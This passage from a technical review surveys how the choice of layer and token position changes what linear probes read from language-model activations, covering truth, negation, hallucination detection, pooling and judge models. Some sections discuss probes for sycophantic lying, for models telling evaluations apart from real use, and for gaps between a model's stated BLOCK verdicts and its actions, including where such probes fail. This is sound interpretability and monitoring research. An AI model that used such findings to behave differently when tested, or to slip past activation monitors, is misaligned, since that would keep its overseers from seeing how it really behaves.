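Two probes can give opposite results at the same layer, even a well-chosen one. Subhnil and colleagues divided failed solutions into those in which a single step made recovery practically impossible and those that the model could still have rescued throughout. They trained two probes on the same activations of the 8B model, one using whether each final answer was right and the other also using how often new continuations of a failed solution reached the right answer. Given one failure of each kind, the first probe scored the unrecoverable one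 higher 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The two probes differed in several other training settings, so it is unclear whether the labels caused the reversal.

The sweep also selected layers for only one target, the correctness of the final answer. Subhnil and colleagues then used those layers to look for the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, and no single probe did better than a rule based only on the solution's length. The activations may not reveal that step, or another layer might have worked better for finding it.

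### When the exact layer does not matter

Overlapping confidence intervals are often a poor reason to treat two layers as equally good, because both scores come from the same test examples. The interval for the smaller Qwen3 model corresponds to a standard error of about 0.009. If a neighbouring layer scored 0.011 lower with the same standard error, and the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.013 and the gap could easily be chance. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, as they might for adjacent layers, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.004, and the gap would be more than two and a half times that. A better check is to resample the test examples many times, score both layers on every resample, and see how much the difference varies.

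A real difference in score between layers doesn't matter if a study would reach the same conclusion at every layer a researcher could reasonably have picked. The finished probe in the Qwen3 study scored 0.81 for both models, and a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence lengths and phrases that signal backtracking, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe would still be ahead if picking a neighbouring layer lowered its score by 0.01, but not if it lowered it by 0.04. In a study that ranks two models 0.01 apart, even the smaller loss would matter.

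The curve also has to be flat on the kind of data the probe will be used on. The curves for high-stakes detection and reasoning failures are fairly smooth, but both sweeps tested probes on data similar to the training data. A truth probe's curve can be flat on familiar statements even when its results reverse completely on slightly different ones.

### Facts early, counting and arithmetic late

Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks that differ in how many operations it takes to check a statement. The factual tasks all draw on the locations of cities, so a harder task does not need rarer facts. In the false equations, the answer is off by 1 to 10, so size alone does not reveal the errors. For each task, they trained and tested a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

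| Task | Example | Where probes start to work |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States. | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
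| Counting, five or six cities | The same kind of claim about a longer list | Late, and less accurately |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |

A model can solve the two-city task without counting, by checking two facts separately. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of cities in the list to find where the difficulty begins. Probes were almost perfect with two cities and clearly worse with three. Adding a fourth or fifth city made little further difference, and the AUROC with five was about 0.75.

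Arithmetic appears late, which fits other research that places the computation in the middle to late layers. A probe can't read whether 37 + 15 = 52 is correct before the model has computed the sum. Researchers who probed only an early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the model represents the truth of geographical claims but not of arithmetical ones, because the arithmetical judgement appears in a later layer.

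The low scores on longer lists are harder to interpret because the labels record whether the claim is correct. If the model often miscounts, its verdicts will often differ from the labels, and even a probe that read those verdicts perfectly would score badly. Poulis and colleagues leave the relation between probe scores and the model's own performance to future work. Their results show that a linear probe struggles to recover the right answer at any depth, but they don't establish that the model has no linear representation of its verdict.

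The probes' directions also change with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For the easier factual tasks, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, but the directions became more alike after a sharp transition in the middle layers. For arithmetic with one or two operations, the transition came at the layer where accuracy jumped. For three operations or long lists, the probes' directions never became stable.

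### Negated statements read backwards

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 8 on simple affirmative statements about cities. It classifies other statements of the same kind almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements is near 0, which means it ranks false statements above true ones almost every time. The same happens throughout layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same affirmative statements classifies the negated ones well.

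Earlier researchers had already seen truth probes fail on negation. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported it in 2023, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler set out to fix it in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that a two-dimensional subspace, a plane within the much larger activation space, separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in this plane, t_G, tracks truth in general. The other, t_P, depends on polarity: it tracks truth in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones. In symbols,

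activation ≈ average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. For city statements, the product τ · p has a simple meaning. It is +1 whenever the city is in the named country, whatever the sentence claims. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ · p is (−1) · (−1) = +1.

This account explains the reversed scores. In affirmative sentences p is always +1, so both directions separate true from false, and a difference-of-means probe learns t_G + t_P. Suppose that the two directions are at right angles. The probe's score is then proportional to

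τ · (|t_G|² + |t_P|²) for affirmative sentences

τ · (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) for negated sentences

The score on negated sentences depends on which direction is longer. Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains at each layer. If we use those shares in place of the squared lengths, the formula gives the following scores.

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated |
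|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.47 | −0.29 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.66 | 0 |
| 16 | Larger | Smaller | Positive | Positive |

Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, and the two directions need not be exactly perpendicular, so the numbers are only a guide to the sign. But they match the observed pattern. A researcher who tested transfer to negation at layer 7 would report that the probe labels negated statements backwards. The same researcher might report that it performs at chance at layer 12, and would report that it generalizes at layer 16.

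In LLaMA3-8B, both directions of the two-dimensional subspace matter equally at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. The polarity-dependent direction dominates in earlier layers and fades in later ones. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the subspace reflects a stage of transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of how models represent truth.

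The evidence supports this for the balance between the two directions, but it does not refute the original finding that such a plane exists in several models. The plane can still separate true from false at a layer where one of its directions accounts for most of the separation. Bürger and colleagues also had a solution that does not require a later layer, which is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. τ · p then averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones, so the difference of means is t_G alone. Their detector was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. The sweep adds evidence that affirmative training data is sufficient at a later layer, at least for city statements. If a probe fails on negation at a late layer, the failure must have another cause, such as a wording pattern in its training set.

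An AUROC near 0 on negated statements requires information about whether the city is in the country. A probe that only detected the word "not" would give every negated statement the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. It is therefore slightly misleading for Poulis and colleagues to describe the early probes as picking up surface features such as polarity. By layer 8 the model seems to have connected the city with its country, but a probe trained on affirmative statements does not yet pick up how "not" changes the claim. Layer 8 may be a good place to read what the model has recalled, but it is the wrong place to read its verdict on the whole sentence.

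### What changes when the model has to judge

In all these results, the model reads bare statements without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues also tried asking whether the statement was correct and ending the prompt with "Answer:". For arithmetic with one or two operations, this turned the sharp jump at one layer into a gradual rise that peaked only in the final layers. For three operations, the probes did consistently worse with the question. Simple facts still became readable by the middle layers, but the two-city counting task became readable later, and the probes did worse on longer lists.

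A late peak is expected if the model is preparing to say "yes" or "no", because its stated verdict must then be readable at the last layer. The best layer for a bare statement may therefore be a poor one for the same statement inside a question, and a sweep on one format is weak evidence about the best layer for the other.

Asking the question also moves the last token, so the change could come from the token's position. Two control prompts make this unlikely. One put the meaningless words "Green table running bright" before the statement, and the other put "Read the following sentence". Both ended in "Answer:" and had the same number of tokens as the real question. The meaningless prompt gave nearly the same curves as the bare statement. The neutral instruction shifted the curves but did not reproduce the question's effect on transfer between tasks.

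Probes trained on arithmetic did poorly on facts when the prompts were bare statements, but with the question added they classified single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts almost perfectly. This suggests that asking for a judgement makes the model represent correctness more uniformly across these tasks. However, no prompt made probes transfer to the longer lists. In the two Gemma models, the clearest improvement was instead in how well probes trained on the counting tasks transferred to simple facts.

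A probe trained on bare equations also lost much of its accuracy on questions at the layers where bare arithmetic had just become readable, but lost less in later layers. Directions from bare statements had low cosine similarity to those from questions, while directions from differently worded questions were very similar to one another.

### Choosing a layer by transfer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) chose their layer by how well probes transferred between five types of true and false claims: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They trained a probe on one type, tested it on the others, and averaged the scores. They tried every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B, compared several kinds of probe at the five best layers, and settled on layer 33 of 80, with activations averaged over tokens.

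This is close to layer 31, which McKenzie and colleagues chose in the same model for a different judgement and by a different criterion. That is mild evidence that layers around 40% depth in this model are useful for several judgements. Scores for the other models that Ying and colleagues tested also peaked at intermediate layers. Each base model had the same best layer as the chat model trained from it, but the base model's scores fell more in the late layers, so comparing the two at a late layer would exaggerate the difference between them.

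Probes scored above 0.95 within each dataset and transferred well between the five types of truth. But they largely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user.

In another dataset, the prompts told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements met the user's expectations and true ones were labelled as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types. Given these labels, a score below 0.5 could mean that the probe had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

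A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. So layer 33 contained a direction that works for all of them, and the probes trained on one type had failed to find it. Ying and colleagues also found directions specific to one type of truth. After removing the general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that were accurate on one type and close to guessing on the others. Both kinds of direction can score well on the type used for training, so a researcher can't tell from that score alone which kind the probe has found.

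The choice of layer also affects transfer to sycophantic lying. In most of the models, transfer between this dataset and the others peaked twice, once in the middle layers and once in the late layers. Chat training seems to have made transfer worse, since probes trained on four of the five types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues selected their layers using the five types of truth, so sycophantic lying did not influence the choice.

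They also found a better way than ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Weights on the others barely affect a probe's scores but count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity = (aᵀΣb) / √((aᵀΣa) · (bᵀΣb))

Two probes with weights a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. If the two entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.1, the weighted similarity is (100 − 0.9)/(100 + 0.9) = 0.98, and the probes would score almost every example alike. In the experiments on truth, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.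 For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the ordinary similarity between probes for most pairs of types was close to zero.

This weakens one part of the evidence from Poulis and colleagues. They used ordinary cosine similarity, so the low values between bare statements and questions do not by themselves show that the model represents truth differently in the two cases. Their transfer tests, which apply a probe from one format to the other, avoid this weakness and are better evidence.

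### Why familiar data is a poor basis for the choice

Suppose a researcher wants the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B but has only affirmative city statements. The probes are almost perfect from layer 8 onwards, so the layer with the highest score may be ahead by chance. Choosing the earliest layer on the plateau is no safer, because that is layer 8, where the probe classifies negated statements backwards. The researcher couldn't detect this problem from scores on affirmative city statements.

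A more refined measure on the same data does not help much. Bürger and colleagues chose their layer by a ratio of variances, which Poulis and colleagues write as

R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

Here μ is the average activation, μ_true and μ_false are the averages for true and false statements, and each Var is the spread within one group. R is high when the two groups are far apart and each is compact. Unlike accuracy, R can keep rising after every statement is classified correctly, so fewer layers tie. But on affirmative statements, the polarity-dependent direction separates the groups just as the general one does, so a high R can come from either. Poulis and colleagues also found that R peaks at different layers for different tasks.

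The remedy is to choose the layer using data that includes statements on which the wanted judgement and its likely substitutes disagree. Negated statements separate truth from the association between a city and a country, and solutions of equal difficulty separate correctness from difficulty in the Qwen3 study. Ying and colleagues' average transfer score follows the same principle, but an average can hide a failure. A layer with an AUROC of 1 on four kinds of statement and 0 on a fifth averages 0.8, and would beat a layer that scores 0.78 on all five. A researcher who needs a verdict that holds for all five kinds should choose the second layer, which means checking the lowest score as well as the average.

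## Experiments on which token to read

The layer sweeps above kept the token position fixed, usually using the last token or an average over all tokens. If the position is poorly chosen, a probe can miss a judgement that it could have read a few tokens away.

Suppose a researcher asks a model "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", then continues with the city's history. The researcher wants to predict from the model's activations whether the answer is right, and could read them at several different tokens.

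| Position | Text available to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question | Identical for every answer the model might give |
| Exact-answer token, "Hartford" | The question and the answer | Somebody has to find it first |
| End of the first sentence | Everything up to the first full stop | The answer may come later |
| Last generated token | Everything | Later text may have displaced the judgement |

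Attention runs only backwards, so later tokens have more text to draw on. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, trained linear probes at four positions near the end of its prompts. At layer 23, they were 82% to 90% accurate at the last token but only 47% to 57% accurate at the thirtieth token from the end. The scores at the earlier token may well be low because the words that settle the label had not appeared yet. That can't explain a low score at the last token, where the whole prompt is available. Either the model never formed the judgement, or it formed it at an earlier token and attention did not carry it to the end, or the judgement is there in a form that the probe can't use.

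### The token that states the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues largely started research on this choice with *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They had four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer questions from ten datasets without a set answer length. They then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right, using validation data to pick the best layer for each token position. Earlier truth probes had mostly read the last token of the prompt or of the answer. Orgad and colleagues also read the exact-answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were modified, ignoring any text after them.

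The last exact-answer token gave the best probe in all six of these comparisons (the scores are AUROC):

| Position | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, pronouns | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, pronouns | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Last exact-answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

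Reading at the answer instead of the last generated token improves the result by 0.02 to 0.18. The token just after the answer did about as well as the answer, while the first answer token and the one before it did worse. Across a whole response, the signal was strong immediately after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the answer, and then had a smaller rise towards the end. So a probe at "is", the word before the answer "Hartford", could give a misleadingly weak result.

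The strong signal right after the question probably reflects how likely the model is to answer that question correctly. A probe placed there reads only the question, so it can't check a particular answer. If the model generates "Hartford" in seven samples out of ten and "New Haven" in the other three, the probe gives all ten the same score, and its AUROC on this question is exactly 0.5. This limit did not affect Orgad and colleagues' scores, because they generated one answer per question by always taking the most probable token, but it would affect anyone who samples answers.

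Position matters for the stated verdict too. On the maths questions, the lowest logit anywhere in Llama's response predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75, while the lowest logit among the answer tokens reached 0.89. The probe at the answer scored 0.95. Its advantage over the logits of the whole response is therefore 0.20, of which 0.14 comes from reading the answer tokens and only 0.06 from reading activations instead of logits.

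The practical obstacle is finding the answer within the response. For open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract a short answer from the response, tried up to five times, and dropped the question if that failed. The first step requires already knowing the correct answer. String matching also located most of the right answers, while a language model located the wrong ones. If the two procedures mark slightly different spans, a probe could learn to detect which procedure was used instead of whether the answer is true.

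An extra model run can avoid both problems. Orgad and colleagues had each of the four models extract the answer from its own response without being shown the correct answer, and this worked for 95% to 99% of 1,000 trivia questions.

### The end of the first sentence

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried a substitute that needs less computation in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They read the last token of the response's first sentence, because models often state the answer in that sentence. They find the token by scanning for the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation or initials.

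They tested five models on five question-answering datasets, three of which supply a passage containing the answer. The prompts asked for an answer "as briefly as possible", and generation stopped after 30 tokens at most. If an answer matched the reference exactly, they labelled it correct, and otherwise a language model judged it. For each dataset they trained small neural-network probes on 9,000 answers and tested them on at least 7,400 others, at a layer picked by a rule based on intrinsic dimension. These are the average AUROCs:

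| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.754 | 0.834 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.02 |

The rule for picking layers does not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues picked layers by validation loss instead, the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still rose from 0.725 to 0.875.

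The results differ between the two instruction-tuned models because of how their answers end. Mistral usually stopped after its first sentence, so both positions were often the same token. Llama often kept going until it reached the 30-token limit, so its last token was wherever the limit fell. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, for example, it named the Ozark Mountains, repeated this in a full sentence, and ran out of tokens partway through repeating it again.

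The choice of token changes which model looks better. Mistral leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.13 at the last generated token, but Llama leads by 0.006 at the end of the first sentence. A researcher who read only the last token might conclude that Mistral represents the correctness of its answers much more clearly.

Some of Llama's gain may come from the labels. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama wrongly began with "No", then said that both were American and correctly finished with "So the answer is yes". A label for the whole response doesn't fit a reading taken after "No", but a new label for the first sentence would change the task as well as the token. Wang and colleagues do not say which label they used. Truncation also helped methods that don't use activations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the performance of a score based on how much output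 probabilities vary across sampled answers rose from 0.58 to 0.76. Less rambling text or labels that fit the text better could explain that improvement.

Keeping the original labels and changing only the token could separate the effects of the two. This wouldn't require truncating the text, because later text doesn't affect the activation at the first full stop.

The shortcut also depends on the model giving its answer first. If a model reasons at length before answering, its first sentence may say nothing about the answer, and we could conclude little from a null result there.

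### Combining several tokens

A researcher who doesn't know which token matters can combine many of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats this as a separate step in the design of a probe: first process each token, then aggregate the results into one score. With a linear probe and n tokens, mean pooling gives

score = (1/n) · Σ w · h_t = w · (average activation)

so it makes no difference whether one averages the scores or the activations.

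For the maximum, it matters whether the probe is applied before or after pooling. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe has weights (1, −1), the token scores are 3 and −3, so the largest score is 3. Taking the larger value of each entry first gives a pooled activation of (3, 3), which has a score of 0. Papers use "max pooling" for both operations.

Mean and maximum pooling can also return opposite verdicts on the same text. Suppose a probe gives positive scores to factual errors, and an eleven-token answer contains one wrong name in the middle. The name scores +6 and the ten other tokens score −1 each. The maximum is then +6, but the mean is about −0.36.

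| Pooling rule | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6 − 10)/11 = −0.36 | No error |
| Maximum | 6 | Error |
| Average with softmax weights | 5.94 | Error |
| Last token only | −1 | No error |

The softmax rule uses the softmax of the token scores as weights, so the name gets about 99% of the total.

The maximum gets this example right, but it is less reliable in long texts. If each ordinary token has an independent 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, an error-free answer of 11 tokens has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 500 tokens has a chance of over 99%. So a threshold tuned on short answers can fail on long ones, even with the same probe and model.

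A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token. The attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) has two trained vectors. The first scores each token for relevance, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The second classifies the weighted average. Such a probe can learn to put all its weight on the last token if that works best, and *Monkey Jump* found that it performed about as well as reading only the last token. The researcher still has to choose which tokens the probe pools over, such as those of the answer without the question.

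The best rule seems to depend on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best, and using the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from all of its tokens. Taking the maximum did nearly as well as the best rules on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes ones. With little training data, mean pooling did best, probably because it has no pooling weights to learn.

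*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar pattern when it compared new directions fitted to averaged activations with last-token directions in three models. Averaging lowered the AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for whether an answer was true. It raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 for whether a review was positive, but those gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results may differ because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, while the truth of an answer can depend on its last few words.

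The largest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), tested 19 pooling rules in three models, on 17 properties of text, such as toxicity and academic tone, rather than on verdicts. The last token had an average AUROC of 0.764, against 0.780 for the best rule, which was one of several based on windows of tokens. Many of the properties were either easy to detect under every rule or close to chance under every rule, but on six of middling difficulty the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113. Most of the passages were windows of 300 to 500 tokens, so the last token may often have been arbitrary.

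The last token's average score also varied more across the three models, by 0.026 compared with 0.008 for the best rule. Comparing these models at the last token would therefore show differences about three times as large, and most of the extra variation would come from the reading position.

### Near chance at one position

Two studies from 2026 show how easily a researcher could mistake a badly placed reading for missing information.

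In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether six open models represent the difference between a test and an ordinary conversation. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They subtracted the average last-token activations of the two groups to get a direction, then used it to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, but Nemotron3-49B reached about 0.8 only in its earliest layers and stayed near 0.5 in the rest.

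Heidari and colleagues also averaged the scores over all the tokens of the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, this gave an AUROC of about 0.3, which separates the two groups as well as 0.7 does, but in the opposite direction. The middle layers therefore contain something that distinguishes these prompts. The last token was a poor place to look for it, since its scores alone might suggest that the model loses the distinction early on, or never had more than a trace of it in the wording.

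It is unclear what that something is. The orientation that worked on the maths and truthfulness benchmarks was wrong for the honesty benchmark. A direction that ranks one benchmark as more test-like than ordinary chat, and another as less, may reflect topic or format. This direction also came from last-token activations, and the earlier max-pooling results showed that such a direction can work badly on other tokens. Training a new direction on averaged activations would be a fairer test of whether Nemotron represents being evaluated. Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's later training may have spread the signal over more tokens than in the other models, but they do not establish the cause.

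The other study, *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave three models scenarios in which an agent could take an action that a policy might forbid. In one prompt, the model had to give a judgement, "ALLOW" or "BLOCK", and in another it had to choose its next action. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the judgement prompts and applied it unchanged to the action prompts. At the final token, its best AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of scenario was 0.875 for Qwen3-32B, 0.840 for Gemma3-27B and 0.756 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

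They also mapped the transfer for every layer at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the prompt, and at the final token. In Qwen and Gemma, the transfer could be much weaker at 90% than at the final token, though the two positions are only 40 tokens apart in a 400-token prompt. A study that read only the 90% position might have reported that safety information disappears when the model turns from judging to acting, the explanation that Chen and colleagues argue against.

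They interpret the drop as a sign that the information becomes especially easy to decode when the model is about to respond. That is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. The last tenth of the prompt may contain a fact or an instruction that the model needs, in which case the information is not yet present at 90%. Or the probe may fail to transfer there because the judgement and action prompts use different templates, so the same percentage can fall on different text. Training a probe directly on action prompts at the 90% mark would help distinguish these explanations. If it worked, the weak result would be a failure of transfer. If it didn't, researchers would still have to check whether the deciding facts came before that point.

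Searching over positions as well as layers makes the best score more likely to be inflated by chance. Qwen's map has 65 × 5 = 325 cells. If all the cells were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.9 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.1 for the best of 32 layers. A researcher who searches both dimensions therefore needs separate data for the final score.

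### Probes that read every token

The simplest way to train a probe on all tokens is to give each token the label of the whole text. This works badly because "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" have identical activations before the last word, so the same six vectors would be labeled both true and false.

Multiple-instance learning avoids this by labelling only the group, or "bag". A positive label means that at least one token in the bag is positive, and a negative label means that none is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use it to dispute the assumption that the truth signal sits at the last token. Their method has three steps:

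1. Train a linear classifier on whole sentences so that at least one token in each positive sentence lands on the positive side, and every token in the negative sentences lands on the other.
2. Use that classifier to score all the tokens in the positive sentences, and relabel only the highest-scoring ones as positive.
3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

They trained one such probe for true statements, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, such as a claim about an invented city, and combined the three. They tested the combined probe on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

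The results only partly support Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's case against the last token. A three-way classifier trained on that token did about as well as the new probe on familiar data. It did worse than the new probe on other subjects, and also when they applied it to every token and kept the class with the highest score. The every-token result is weak evidence about where the signal is, because a classifier trained only on final tokens can't be expected to work on "the" or "of", and a single bad reading can decide the class when the highest score wins. The weaker transfer to other subjects is better evidence, though the two probes differ in their training method as well as in the tokens they read.

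Training the new probe also requires some knowledge of position. In the second step, a token can become positive only if it belongs to the part of the sentence that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in the Riga example. That part is easy to mark in sentences built from a template but much harder to mark in free text. The trained probe can be applied to a sentence without marking where that part begins.

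*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) applies the same idea to model-written answers. Its detector learns which tokens to read and how to classify them at the same time. It takes the most representative tokens from wrong answers and the tokens that look most like errors from correct answers, so it has to learn to distinguish real errors from words that only look suspicious.

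A token-level probe trains on a separate label for each token, positive for the words that make a claim false and negative for everything else. It can then locate an error as well as detect it, which helps if somebody wants to ask the model a follow-up question about that passage. But a person or another model has to mark the wrong words, and it is often unclear which words those are. In "The Eiffel Tower is 330 feet tall", an annotator would probably mark "330", but that number would be right if the next word were "metres", so the sentence is not false until "feet". A low score at "330" would therefore not show that the model had missed the error.

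## Judge models read at the output and inside

Many developers use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge reads a question with one or two answers and outputs a preference or a score. Judges are useful for comparing readout points because a researcher can check both the stated verdict and an internal reading against the same human labels, which isn't possible with bare statements.

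### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open-weight judges from 21 model families on eight benchmarks. Each item has a question, two answers and a human label for the better one. The judge receives both answers in a single prompt and outputs its choice.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so every pair appears in both orders. Let z be the judge's logit for answer A minus its logit for answer B. A simple order-averaged verdict is the sign of

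½ · (z with A first + z with B first)

If the first position adds a fixed bonus, the bonus raises z in one order and lowers z by the same amount in the other, so it cancels.

Mukherjee and Sitaram trained two kinds of probe at the token where the judge is about to answer. The lens probe applies the logit lens at every layer, which gives one number per layer for how strongly the activation favours A over B in the model's own output coordinates. A logistic regression then weights these numbers, with 40 weights and a constant for a judge with 40 layers. The residual-stream probe compresses the activations into 48 numbers, along the directions in which they vary most, and weights those. Both probes average over the two orders, and their scores come from cross-validation.

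The table gives the average accuracy over the 50 judges. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Stated verdict, one order | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
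| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The order-averaged verdict was right only 45.6% of the time on adversarial LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. A user might ask for a two-line poem and get two plain lines from one model and a polished page of verse from another. By contrast, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy items. Averaging the two orders lowered the adversarial score because position bias had been pulling the misled judges' accuracy up towards 50%, which is what a judge gets by always picking the first answer.

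The lens probe reached 0.758 and improved on the verdict for every judge, and the residual-stream probe reached 0.846. Some of this improvement does not require the middle layers. For example, if a judge is right 40% of the time, a trained reader can learn to reverse its verdict and be right 60% of the time. In a related test on the same items, the order-averaged verdict scored 0.454, a reader restricted to the final layer scored 0.582, and a reader with all the layers scored 0.738. Reading the final layer therefore added about 0.13 over the verdict, and the other layers added about 0.16 more.

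The advantage is much smaller on most of the other benchmarks. Averaged over all eight, the lens probe beat the single-order verdict by 0.117, but order averaging alone, which needs no labels, gained 0.048. Without RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, the lens probe beat the order-averaged verdict by an average of only 0.015. Comparing a probe only with a single-order verdict therefore overstates the benefit of reading the activations, because running the prompt again in the other order would provide part of the gain.

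### Whether the probe learned answer length

The shorter answer is the correct one in 79.9% of the adversarial LLMBar items. A probe trained on labels from this set could therefore do well by detecting length rather than quality. The length-only classifier beats the lens probe but not the residual-stream probe on LLMBar, and it beats both on RewardBench 2.

To test this objection, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the answers, covering length, position, formatting and wording. They used regression to predict each probe's inputs from these features, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what was left. The residual-stream probe still scored 0.686, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, and the lens probe scored 0.610, against 0.500. The result held for all 50 judges. About half of the residual-stream probe's margin over chance remained after this correction.

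A further test used a subset of LLMBar balanced for length, on which the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. This test is valuable because it does not depend on the regression having completely removed the effect of length.

The score that remains after the regression could understate or overstate how much the activations contain about quality. It could be too low if some short answers are better because they follow the instruction, since removing length would then also remove real information about quality. It could be too high because the regression removes only the nine features that the researchers measured. A confident tone, for example, can also make an answer look good, and a probe could learn that the more confident answer usually loses on LLMBar.

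Rules like that should fail on other data, and the probes did transfer badly. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 0.29. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the stated verdict in only one of the eight cases, although a version pooled over datasets gained 0.03 on unseen datasets.

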